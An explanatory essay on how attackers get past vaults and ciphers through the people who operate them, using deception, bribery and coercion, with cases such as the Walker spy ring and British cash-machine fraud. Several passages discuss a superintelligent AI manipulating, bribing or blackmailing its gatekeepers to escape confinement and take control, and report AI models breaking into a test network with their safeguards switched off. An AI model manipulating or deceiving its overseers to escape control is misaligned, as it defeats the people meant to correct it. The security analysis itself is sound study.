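# People as the way around physical and cryptographic security: deception, bribery and the two-person rule

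## What a barrier guarantees and where people enter it

A barrier is any physical or cryptographic protection that blocks everyone who lacks a key, a code or permission, such as a bank vault, a cipher or an air gap (keeping a computer disconnected from all outside networks). Some barriers are reputed to be intelligence-independent defences, meaning that their strength should not fall as the attacker gets cleverer. Yet somebody has to be able to open them, and attackers have often got in by deceiving, bribing, recruiting or threatening the people who can. So it is an open question how far these defences depend on human judgment, and how much organisations gain from procedures such as the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in an action.

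### The one-time pad

The one-time pad, a cipher that combines each letter of a message with one letter of a random key, has the strongest guarantee in cryptography. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each key letter to the matching message letter, and subtracts 26 from any total of 26 or more. For example, a bank's head office might send a branch the instruction OPEN using their shared key, XMCK. O (14) plus X (23) makes 37, and subtracting 26 leaves 11, or L. Encrypting the other letters the same way gives the ciphertext LBGX. The branch subtracts the key and reads OPEN.

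An eavesdropper who intercepts LBGX can try all 26⁴, or 456,976, possible keys, but together they produce every four-letter string exactly once. The key XMCK gives OPEN, for example, and TUME gives SHUT. Because the sender chose the key at random, both keys are equally likely, and the ciphertext gives no reason to favor either message. For any message m and ciphertext c of n letters, P(c | m) = 26⁻ⁿ, so by Bayes's rule P(m | c) = P(m). Seeing the ciphertext therefore doesn't change the eavesdropper's odds on any message. More computing power or talent doesn't help, because the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message except its length. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, published the proof in 1949.

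The proof holds only if the key is truly random and at least as long as the message, nobody reuses any part of it, and the two parties keep it secret. Anyone else who obtains the key XMCK can read OPEN as easily as the branch can, and the proof does not cover how they obtained it.

Another limit of the guarantee is that it covers only secrecy. An attacker who knows that LBGX stands for OPEN can add the difference between SHUT and OPEN to it, letter by letter, and send the result, PTWD, instead. The branch then subtracts its key and reads SHUT, and the cipher gives it no way to detect the change.

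Shannon also showed that any cipher with this kind of perfect secrecy needs as much key as the pad does. Few people use such ciphers because every letter sent uses up a letter of key. Both ends must already hold enough key for every message they will ever send, and couriers and clerks have to generate it, carry it, store it and destroy it after use.

### Proof, separation and hardness

The security of the one-time pad is mathematically proven, which is the strongest guarantee a barrier can have. Most barriers rely instead on physical separation or computational hardness, which fail in different ways.

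Physical separation depends on steel, concrete, distance or the lack of a network connection. A clever attacker can't make steel thinner, but may find a better drill or a forgotten duct. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist specified tools, so the rating guarantees only a delay, hopefully long enough for the guards to arrive. An air gap stops every attack that has to come in over a network, but not malicious software on a drive that a technician plugs in. Researchers have also got data out of isolated machines through sound, heat and stray radio signals, but they usually had to get malicious software onto the machine first, which tends to require someone like the technician to plug in a drive.

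Computational hardness protects most digital traffic. An attack is possible in principle but would take more computation than anyone can carry out. RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, is the standard example. The owner of an RSA key publishes a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who could factor N could work out the private key. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. RSA is trusted because capable people have tried for decades to factor such numbers quickly and failed, but a single new idea could make it insecure.

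A small example is work that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in November 2026. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to reduce the computation needed for two attacks on RSA with 1024-bit keys, though keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. The figures come from *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026). Forging one signature took about three days and the equivalent of 391 years on a single processor core, compared with five months and 1,380 core-years in another group's experiment that September. Most of that gain came from better code and organisation, so it is stronger evidence about how much computation a known attack needs than about the assumption on which RSA's security rests. The other result is closer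 to a new idea, and would reduce the computation needed to factor each further 1024-bit key about thirtyfold, after preparatory work about equal to breaking one key. Nobody has implemented it yet.

In this forgery, the attacker never learns the private key, as TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* had stressed when describing the September attack. According to Antipov, the attacker instead needs a signing service that will accept about four billion values of the attacker's choosing. The attack does not apply if the signing device itself computes the message's hash (a short fingerprint of its content). So even this mathematical attack depends on someone's decision about who may submit what to the signing device.

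More hardness assumptions ran into trouble later in 2026, including some behind systems meant to replace RSA. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers; no system in production was affected. In November, Anthropic produced a quantum attack on certain problems over structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several new US encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than existing attacks that are already far out of reach. Even against the smallest versions, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attack did show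 that the expected benefit of scaling such systems up in a certain way is much lower than cryptographers had believed.

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld the methods. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Three days earlier, US agencies had said that such discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Still, a hardness guarantee can evidently be weaker than its users think for years before anyone notices, which cannot happen with the one-time pad because its security is proved.

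Strictly speaking, only the proven barrier is an intelligence-independent defence, and only for secrecy. Physical separation comes close within its limits. Defences based on computational hardness qualify only until somebody finds a better algorithm, and then engineers have to replace them. Such a replacement is under way. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has told the owners and operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migrations forward to the first half of 2027. During a migration, people install new software, issue new keys and retire old ones, often in a hurry.

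### Where people enter

A safe in use, unlike one welded shut, needs operators, people whose role lets them open, change, repair or bypass the barrier. They are involved at six points.

The first job is issuing keys, badges and accounts. Someone decides who gets one and checks that the person collecting it is the right one. With a one-time pad, issuing keys is nearly all the work. With public-key cryptography the job is less visible but still necessary, because a published key is only useful if somebody has confirmed whose it is. An attacker who fools the issuer gets a genuine key and does not need to break anything.

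Maintenance brings in a different set of people, often from outside the organisation, to fix jammed locks and update software. Even a computer isolated from networks needs updates, which someone has to carry to it. Technicians commonly work with the protection partly disabled, and few of the people watching them could tell a proper repair from sabotage.

Account recovery is another entry point. Staff forget passwords and lose phones, so organizations deliberately provide a way back in that works without the missing key. This route is only as secure as the help desk's check on the caller, however long the original key is.

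Emergency overrides exist because a barrier that blocks access in an emergency can kill someone. Fire services carry master keys for lifts, and hospitals let a doctor open a record without the usual permission when a patient arrives unconscious. The operator must decide quickly, with less checking than usual, so an attacker who can stage an emergency also faces less checking.

People change a barrier's rules less often than they open it, but a rule change is more useful to an attacker because it can make many later openings look routine. An administrator can add a user, raise a payment limit, switch off a log or reduce the number of approvals that a transfer needs.

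Finally, people approve transactions as part of the barrier's routine operation, as when a payment clerk releases a transfer or an officer signs a software release. They do this so often that any single approval gets little attention.

An attacker can link these points. A caller might get a help desk to reset a password, use the new password to register a phone, use the phone to raise a payment limit, and then approve a payment. Each step is permitted, so the sequence is an authorised path, meaning a series of permitted actions that ends with the barrier open. The person who designed the vault or the cipher may never have seen the whole sequence written down. How easily an attacker can follow it depends largely on the discretion of the operators along it, meaning their freedom to decide whether to carry out a permitted action.

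### Routes through people

Attackers have six broad ways of getting an operator to act for them.

- Deception gives the operator a false belief about who is asking or what the action will do. A caller posing as a travelling employee gets the help desk to reset that employee's password.
- Persuasion changes the operator's mind by argument or appeal, without false facts, payment or threats. A visitor talks a guard into opening a side door early because it is raining.
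- Bribery buys a particular act. A clerk in a phone shop takes cash to move a customer's number to somebody else's SIM card.
- Recruitment turns a serving operator into a lasting accomplice. An embassy clerk agrees to copy documents for a foreign intelligence service every month.
- Planting puts the attacker's own person into the job. A member of a burglary gang applies for work in an alarm company's control room, and gets it.
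- Coercion uses a threat. Robbers hold a manager's family until the manager opens the vault.

Real cases mix these methods. An attacker can start with a bribe, go on to recruit the person, and then coerce them once there is something to threaten to expose. Social engineering, the common term in computer security, means getting a person to give access or information through deception or manipulative persuasion. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to steal login credentials or install malicious software. An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, whether by choice, for pay or under threat.

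A deceived operator is not an insider in this sense, and a safeguard that works well against one may be nearly useless against the other. A deceived help-desk worker believes the reset is proper, so threats of dismissal or prison do little, while a better way of checking the caller might do a lot. Better checks do little against bribery, because the bribed clerk already knows the truth about the transaction, but the threat of punishment might be an effective deterrent.

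### Valid and intended signatures

Digital signatures are an unusually clear example of the gap between a barrier and the people who operate it. To check an RSA signature, a computer raises it to a published power, takes the remainder after dividing by a published number N, and compares the result with the hash of the message, formatted in an agreed way. If they match, the signature is valid. The check uses only the public key, the message and the signature, so it can't detect what the signer saw on the screen, what they believed, or whether someone was standing behind them.

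A signature is intended if the signer understood the message and wanted its effects. Suppose malicious software shows a finance officer a $100 payment to a regular supplier but sends the signing device an order to pay $1 million to a stranger. When the officer presses the button, the device produces a valid signature on the $1 million order, which the officer never intended to sign. The attack does not break the cryptography, because the device works as designed.

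When cryptographers defined secure signatures, they knew that a key holder could be tricked into signing. Under the standard definition, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest gave in the 1980s, a signature scheme is secure if an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they choose still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. Messages that the attacker got the key holder to sign do not count as forgeries. The definition sensibly isolates the mathematics, but it does not cover a finance officer who is deceived into signing.

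It also matters whose intention is in question. A bribed clerk who signs a fraudulent payment intends to make it, but the employer does not. Showing the clerk the payment details more accurately would not prevent the fraud. A manager forced to sign at gunpoint also understands the message. Similarly, the right combination opens a vault whether the manager is willing or terrified.

A deceived or coerced signer may be able to undo the result if someone has the power to examine how the signature was obtained. A bank that learns of a fraud quickly can sometimes recall the transfer, and a court can set aside a contract signed under threat. Public cryptocurrency ledgers generally treat a valid signature as final, so the transfer stands even if a thief obtained the signature.

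## The argument that these defences still depend on human judgment

A thief who can trick or pay a key holder into signing doesn't need to break the signature scheme. The same thought applies to vaults, air gaps and ciphers, and it leads to an argument with four premises:

1. A useful barrier has an authorised path.
2. Some authorised path runs through a person's discretion.
3. Outsiders can influence how that person uses it.
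4. Cleverer attackers are better at influencing people.

If all four hold, the barrier gets weaker as the attacker gets cleverer, so it is not an intelligence-independent defence. A cleverer robber faces the same steel as a stupid one, but has a better chance of fooling the manager who knows the combination.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Some people conclude from this argument only that a barrier is no stronger than the easiest authorised way through it, while others draw the stronger conclusion that a clever enough attacker always gets through.

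The weak conclusion is close to bookkeeping. Suppose that drilling into a vault would cost a gang $200,000 in tools, time and risk, and that a guard would let them in for $30,000. A gang that knows both prices pays the guard, and thicker steel wouldn't change that. In general, if B is the cost of breaking the barrier itself and C₁ to Cₙ are the costs of its authorised paths, the strength of the whole is

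S = min(B, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ).

Each cost has to include the failures. If one try costs c and works with probability q, the attacker should expect to spend c/q per success, so a $20 phone call that works one time in fifty really costs $1,000. (That assumes a failed call doesn't put the help desk on its guard. If it does, the true cost is higher.)

This weak conclusion follows from the first premise alone, and it holds for stupid attackers as well as clever ones. It doesn't specify how much the cheapest path costs. If the cheapest authorised path through a barrier costs $10 billion, the conclusion is true of that barrier, but the barrier is still secure against nearly everyone.

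The strong conclusion needs much more than the four premises. As attackers become more skilled, their success rate against a particular operator might rise from 2% to 6%, 9% and 9.9% without ever reaching 10%. Cleverer attackers would then be better at influencing people, but no attacker could count on getting through.

Even if there is a ceiling on an attacker's chance of fooling any one person, the chance of fooling someone in an organisation can be much higher. If an attacker can try twenty operators, with an independent 10% chance of fooling each, the chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the first operator to refuse warns the other nineteen, the chance falls to roughly 10%. The organisation's security therefore depends a good deal on whether operators report the attempts they refuse, which has nothing to do with the attacker's skill.

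### Barriers that nobody can open

The first premise has exceptions. Someone who encrypts a message with a one-time pad and then burns every copy of the key and the unencrypted message has made a barrier with no operator. Bribery and deception can't get past it because nobody has the key or the message to hand over. Some hardware is similarly designed to erase its own keys when its sensors detect tampering.

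Such barriers are useful when the owner wants nobody to get in again. A hospital discarding old encrypted disks can destroy the key and stop worrying about who finds them. The method doesn't work for anything people still want to use, because it locks out the owner too. Even the hospital relies once on a technician's judgment that no other copy of the key exists.

### Operators without discretion

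The people who operate a barrier may have no control over when it opens. If a vault has a time lock set for nine in the morning, the manager cannot open it earlier, so robbers cannot get it opened at midnight by threatening the manager.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro take this idea much further in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, and they largely accept the third and fourth premises. They think such systems could probably manipulate people through "persuasion, bribery or blackmail", so any small group with the power to cause a catastrophe becomes a target. They attack the second premise by proposing to take the decision away from the group.

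Tegmark and Omohundro's main device is the provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks whether an action meets a formal specification before allowing it. For example, a machine that makes DNA would run an order only if the order came with a mathematical proof that it satisfied the safety rules. Finding such a proof might take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. They point out that a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of Python. Even an attacker far cleverer than everyone who built the machine can't prove a false statement.

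They also argue that only a proof of safety is enough. A computer has finitely many states, so if there is no proof that it is safe, some sequence of events makes it unsafe, and a capable enough attacker may well find that sequence. The first claim is mathematically sound, but the second is a guess about how hard the search is. An RSA key's prime factors exist, but nobody has shown how to find them for keys of the recommended size. Similarly, a flaw may not matter much if finding it would take longer than the age of the universe.

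People would still use their judgment to write the specifications, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep it that way, with AI helping people to leave nothing out. People would also have to change the rules from time to time, perhaps through a voting procedure that the hardware enforces, and attackers can deceive or bribe voters. This is still an improvement, because a committee that amends a specification twice a year can take its time and ask for outside advice, while a help-desk worker may handle dozens of callers in a shift. But a successful attack on the committee would also be worth more to the attacker, since it changes what the hardware allows from then on.

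An attack can also succeed while complying with the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a caller who talks a help desk into resetting a password then has valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro do list password resets among the things that need securing, but hardware cannot look up who is entitled to an account. A person has to decide that, at least when opening the account.

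Other researchers doubt that proofs of this kind are possible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that even if someone built a safe AI, nobody could prove it safe. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof resting on today's physics could become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Both are discussing whole AGI systems, and a lock is much simpler. With great effort, engineers have already proved properties of an entire small operating-system core, seL4. A more ordinary version of Goertzel's worry does apply to locks, because a proof about a chip is a proof about a model of the chip. An attacker who overheats the chip or fires a laser at it may cause behaviour that the model leaves out.

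### Reaching the operator

An attacker can't influence an operator without some way of reaching them. Few workplaces are closed enough to prevent this, which would require keeping operators' names secret and giving them no phone, email or visitors. The attacker also doesn't have to reach them through conversation. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, the security researcher Sella Nevo calls getting a USB stick connected to a network "a really easy thing to do", though Nevo excludes highly secure air-gapped networks from that claim.

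Operators are also reachable because their job depends on information from outside. Organisations give people discretion so that they can respond to facts nobody foresaw, as when a doctor opens the record of an unconscious patient. Cutting operators off from outside information would remove their advantage over an automatic timer, but any channel that lets them receive true reports of an emergency also exposes them to false ones.

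The width of the channel still matters, but more for some attacks than for others. A lie only has to reach the operator, whereas a bribe also requires the operator to believe that the money will come and to be able to accept without anyone noticing. Recording every call to a help desk would therefore deter many bribes, but it might not deter an impostor with a convincing story.

### Skill, money and force

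The fourth premise treats influence as one thing that improves with intelligence. The routes through people are too different for that.

Deception depends most on skill and information. Suppose one in every thousand callers asking for a password reset is an impostor. By Bayes's rule, the help-desk worker should multiply the odds of 1 to 999 by how many times likelier an impostor is than a real employee to give the caller's answers. An impostor who doesn't know the name of the employee's manager might give an answer that impostors give fifty times as often as real employees do. That raises the odds to 50 to 999, a probability of nearly 5%, and a sensible worker asks more questions. If the impostor has studied the company and sounds exactly like a real employee, the ratio is 1. The probability stays at one in a thousand, and the worker has no more reason to refuse this caller than to refuse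 a real employee.

So the fourth premise is right about deception up to a point. A cleverer or better-informed attacker can push the ratio towards 1, and attentive staff can do little about it. Once the imitation is perfect, the attacker can gain only a little more, by coming better prepared than real employees, who forget things. After that, the outcome depends on what evidence the worker asks for. If the rule is to hang up and ring the number on file, a brilliant performance works no better than a competent one, unless the attacker also controls that number.

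Bribery depends mostly on money. A simple model is that a clerk takes a bribe b only if

b > pL + m,

where p is the chance of getting caught, L is what the clerk would lose, and m is the price of the clerk's reluctance. With a 10% chance of losing $300,000 and a reluctance worth $20,000, the bribe has to exceed $50,000. A clever plan that halved the risk would bring that down to $35,000, but no plan for hiding the bribe can bring it below $20,000. A rich attacker with no plan can just pay the $50,000. Many people wouldn't take a bribe of any size, so intelligence probably helps most in choosing whom to ask. An offer to the wrong clerk gives the attack away.

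Coercion needs force or a believable threat of it. It helps robbers to know where the manager lives and when the family is at home, but someone still has to turn up with a weapon. Blackmail is the exception, because the threat is to reveal damaging information, which a clever attacker could find even from another continent.

An attacker can also exchange one of these resources for another, by using money to hire skilled con artists or using skill at deception to get money. This is one reason to take seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view of which abilities might matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, lists six of these "superpowers". One is social manipulation, which could help the AI escape human control and win support. Others include hacking, which could supply information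 for deception or blackmail, and economic productivity, which could supply money for bribes. An AI with all of these abilities could pay people to use force, so it could coerce others even without a body.

### How persuadable people are

Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes Bostrom's view that nobody can expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle forever, "or even for a short time". It gives the example of a confined AI that tricks its human gatekeepers into letting it out.

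The support for this argument is weaker than its confident wording suggests. Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A machine with the social manipulation superpower would therefore be better at manipulation than all of humanity, but this definition doesn't show that any machine could get that good. Nor does being the best persuader guarantee success with a particular guard, who may refuse to listen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has reported winning some role-playing games in which he played a confined AI and persuaded a human gatekeeper to release it, but he has kept the conversations secret, so these reports remain anecdotes.

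The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a more general objection in his review of the book *Superintelligence*, quoted in [8]. Bostrom starts by observing that a fairly small improvement in our ancestors' brains gave humans dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase in brain size came earlier and brought no such power. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to humans what an elephant is to a mouse. The elephant is presumably a lot cleverer but doesn't seem to have much influence over what mice do. This objection doesn't refute the fourth premise, but it makes it harder to infer that much greater intelligence would bring much greater influence.

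In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to persuade because gullibility could not have lasted. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and over many generations listeners would evolve to stop paying attention. Mercier argues that people evolved instead to check a message by comparing it with what they already believe, judging the arguments for it, and keeping track of who is competent and who shares their interests. When these checks give no reason to accept a surprising message, people mostly reject it. He points out that Nazi propaganda worked best in places that were already antisemitic, and that American election campaigns seem to change very few votes.

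If this is right, even a very persuasive attacker may be far from certain to succeed. A vault manager who is openly asked to hand the contents to a stranger knows that doing so would be wrong and has good reason to refuse. Most managers may say no however eloquent the attacker is.

But Mercier's examples are mostly of ordinary humans trying to change many people's minds. An attacker may need to persuade only one operator, once, and can look for the most pliable one. Evidence about human persuaders also doesn't show what a much cleverer one could do. Experiments have begun to measure how readily people will act against instructions, but only with existing persuaders.

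The case is weaker still against deception. Help desks reset passwords all day, so a caller who asks for a reset gives the worker no surprising message to reject. People decide whom to trust from cues such as a familiar voice or inside knowledge, which an impostor can copy. A help-desk worker could therefore be as vigilant as Mercier describes and still reset the password for an impostor.

### When technical attack gets cheap

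Attackers have long targeted people because breaking into a well-kept network could take scarce experts weeks or months, while a phone call to the help desk took minutes. A recent result complicates this comparison. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run that finished.

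The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and nobody planted a way in for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, one of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had found that the first model to get through an easier, weakly defended network, in April, succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

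In each run described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login credentials for it. Its task was to recover the hash of the administrator's password for the research computers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Several things made this easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated software guarded the individual machines, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates released from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected services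 without first breaking into the outer machines.

The result is evidence that B in the formula has fallen sharply for ordinary networks. Where B is below the price of fooling or bribing anyone, training the staff adds little until engineers close the technical holes. But the test can't show that technical attack is now the cheaper route, because Zero Energy had no real users to deceive. The $168 also covers only running the model. A real attacker would need a capable model without its safeguards and some connection to the target, and might get that connection by fooling or paying an employee. An alert security team might well notice the attack within 15 hours and cut the attacker off.

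Zero Energy relied on ordinary software and settings, in which a clever attacker can find mistakes, so it was never an intelligence-independent defence. The result gives no reason to think that the model could read a message encrypted with a one-time pad without the key. For a barrier of that kind, B is unchanged and people remain the way in. Defenders of ordinary networks can use the same models to search for flaws. If they fix flaws faster than attackers find them, people will again become the easier way in.

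## Older cases: spies, bank staff and stolen keys

From the late 1960s until 1985, a small group of US Navy men led by John Walker, a communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union the keys to the Navy's cipher machines. The case shows in unusual detail how an attacker can get past a cipher through the people who operate it, partly because the National Archives has released an internal NSA history of the case.

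### The Walker ring

The Navy relied mainly on a machine called the KW-7. To read a message, the receiver needed a KW-7 and the right key, which came on printed cards and lists and changed daily. When a key expired, the person in charge of it had 72 hours to destroy it. Walker copied the cards before destroying them as required. Every few months he left the copies at a hiding place for a Soviet agent to collect.

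An expired key was still useful to the Soviets because they had recorded the Navy's radio traffic, and an old key still decrypts old messages. They probably also had a machine to use it in. North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968 with a working KW-7 aboard, and according to the NSA history, there is ample indirect evidence that the machine went on to a research centre near Moscow. The history also dates Walker's first contact with the Soviets to that month.

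The loss of machines didn't greatly alarm the Navy, because a good cipher is supposed to stay secure even if the enemy has the machine. According to a 1989 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, a retired communications officer said that the services had lost 30 machines in Vietnam, but that "having the machines was not enough". This was reasonable, but it meant that secrecy depended entirely on the keys, and Walker was one of the people looking after them.

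The NSA found that the KW-7 cipher could become vulnerable to codebreaking above a certain volume of traffic, and that the Navy routinely sent six times that volume. In *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997), a Navy captain judges that most of the fleet's systems were probably still secure against codebreakers. The best evidence for this may be that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, kept paying for keys for about 17 years. Walker received over a million dollars and his main accomplice about $400,000. Even if those sums don't overlap, they average roughly $80,000 a year, a very low price for the keys to the main cipher of a superpower's navy.

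That accomplice was Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman and Walker's best friend, who kept up the supply after Walker retired in 1976. Walker recruited him in 1974, partly by deceiving him. *Espionage Trial Focuses on Whitworth's Intent* reports Walker's testimony that he had been vague about the buyer, suggesting an ally such as Israel, organised crime or a private publication such as *Jane's Fighting Ships*. Whitworth later admitted stealing the keys but denied knowing where they went. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy's Long Sentence Upheld* reported that an appeal court found ample evidence that he did know and upheld his 365-year sentence. Walker also recruited his brother and son.

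Nobody has established how much the Soviets read. A KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, said they had deciphered over a million messages, with thousands of people working on the material. In 1994 a Russian who claimed to have run the work said that it had a staff of 25 and that the daily output was low. Many of the messages were months old by the time the keys arrived, so Smith doubts that they had much tactical value and thinks the worst damage came from what the Soviets learned about American weapons and plans.

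The Navy had hints that something was wrong. Soviet ships kept turning up where they could watch exercises and weapons tests, and an experienced Navy analyst, Rich Haver, privately wondered whether the codes were safe. But there was usually another explanation, such as careless talk in public. Changing the cipher systems worldwide would also have been very expensive, and, as Smith points out, Walker and Whitworth would have passed on the new keys.

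Routine checks could not have caught them either. Laura Heath, an army major, studied one of the compromised systems for a 2001 thesis, whose abstract appears in Schneier (2009), *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*. She found that the auditing methods could not, even in theory, detect illicit copying. Auditors could check that every card had been issued and destroyed, as Walker's cards had been.

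The ring ended after Walker's former wife, Barbara, told the FBI in November 1984 that he was a spy. She was angry about unpaid hush money, according to a passage of Heath's thesis quoted in the comments on Schneier (2005). The FBI did nothing at first, partly because she was an alcoholic, but agents in Norfolk, Virginia, took up the case and tapped Walker's phone. On 19 May 1985 they followed him to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package of secret documents, and they arrested him at a motel early the next morning.

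The Navy's key handling had let one person spend enough time alone with the cards to copy them. In 1988 the authorities decided to put more emphasis on two-person control of keys and sped up the move to electronic keys, which leave no cards to copy.

### Cash machines

Banks were the largest users of ciphers after governments, and were also reluctant to discuss their failures. In 1992 hundreds of British customers sued their banks over disputed cash-machine withdrawals, and their side hired the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson as an expert. His paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) draws on this work, for which he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed statements from fraud victims, and searched the literature.

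Banks in those days typically worked out a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret "PIN key" and taking four digits from the result. Anyone who had the PIN key could forge a card for any account, so the makers of security equipment concentrated on protecting it from skilled technical attackers. Anderson found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, and concluded that the makers had focused on the wrong threat.

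He gives no percentage, and cases gathered in this way couldn't support one. He comes closest to a count in his list of subtler technical weaknesses, where only two of the cases had led to losses. He thought both could just as easily count as implementation failures.

Some of the frauds were thefts by staff. A clerk issued an extra card on the account of a woman in Hastings, in southern England, and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. When she complained, the bank didn't believe her, and the thefts came to light only because the clerk felt guilty and confessed. In Scotland, a maintenance engineer fitted a cash machine with a small computer that recorded customers' account numbers and PINs, then made counterfeit cards.

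Anderson estimates that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards through its branches might expect about two such thefts every working day. He bases this on the fact that banks dismissed about 1% of their staff each year for disciplinary reasons, which would be 500 people, or about two per working day. The estimate looks shaky because it holds only if nearly every dismissal was for stealing cards, or if the typical thief did it several times or many were never caught.

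His main finding also covers many cases that had little to do with anyone's discretion. Some banks, for example, printed the full account number on cash-machine receipts. Thieves stood in the queue, watched people type their PINs, picked up the discarded receipts and copied the numbers onto blank cards. They didn't have to deceive or bribe bank staff. So Anderson's cases are better evidence that criminals rarely needed to break ciphers than that they usually got in by influencing operators.

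Anderson cites a Canadian estimate that codebreakers could recover one of the keys protecting PINs sent between banks with about £30,000 of specialist computer time. He thought organised crime could afford this but reports no case of anyone doing it, presumably because using a dishonest clerk or a stolen envelope was cheaper.

The banks had meant to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two employees colluded. For example, they often sent the key for a new cash machine to the branch in two halves, each carried by a different official. But Anderson found that branch managers were happy to give both halves to the maintenance engineer, because they disliked standing around while he worked and some older ones thought typing was beneath them. Managers and accountants did reliably share control of the branch safe, because they understood that this protected their families from being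 taken hostage.

One bank had kept losses down by enforcing dual control over unissued cards and PINs. Then, to save money, it abolished this and several other dual-control procedures in a circular to all branches. Losses increased tenfold, and the managers affected kept quiet to protect their careers. Anderson doesn't name the bank or give the amounts, and ending the other procedures may have contributed, but such a large increase would be hard to attribute to chance.

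### A thumb drive in the Middle East

Malicious software can cross an air gap without a dishonest insider. In 2008 it reached the US military's classified networks, which the Pentagon keeps separate from its ordinary ones. In a later New York talk reported by the Center for Homeland Defense and Security, William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, said that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. He said that until then, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated."

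Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* quotes a written account in which Lynn blames a foreign intelligence agency for putting the code on the drive. Others involved doubted this. Lynn describes the program as "poised to deliver operational plans" to an adversary, but does not say that it delivered any. The clean-up took nearly 14 months.

If Lynn is right about the drive, the attackers may never have had to speak to the person who carried it. Soldiers and officials needed to move data between the networks, and a thumb drive was convenient. The third premise of the argument, that outsiders can influence how operators use their discretion, may therefore be stronger than the argument needs, because an attacker can sometimes tamper with what an operator carries without changing the operator's decisions.

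### How insiders came to act

*A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation* (Camp and Williams, 2020) compares ten spies with seven cases of theft or sabotage at nuclear sites to see what insiders have in common. Camp and Williams, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, looked at each insider's job, motive, recruitment and access, and at how colleagues and investigators responded.

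Most of the spies volunteered. The case tables accompanying Camp and Williams (2020) list six volunteers and four recruits, whose recruiters included a supervisor and a lover. The distinction is not always clear. The paper describes Glenn Souther, a Navy photographer who spied for the Soviets, as recruited, but the tables list him as a volunteer. Still, foreign services often seem to have needed little skill at persuasion to get an agent. The U.S. Naval Institute's article likewise describes the typical Navy spy as a disgruntled or greedy sailor who telephoned the Soviet embassy.

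The KGB's skill mattered more after the first contact. It assigned its best officers to the Walker ring, wrote very detailed instructions for each exchange and, the FBI believed, let only three people in its Washington embassy know of the operation at any time. In the bribery model, these precautions lowered *p*, the agent's chance of getting caught, and so lowered the price of his services.

Money was a motive for seven of the ten spies and in five of the seven nuclear cases. The sums could be small. One insider at a Russian nuclear plant wanted a new stove and refrigerator. Two of the spies faced blackmail. Several people acted after a setback such as a divorce, a pay cut or a missed promotion.

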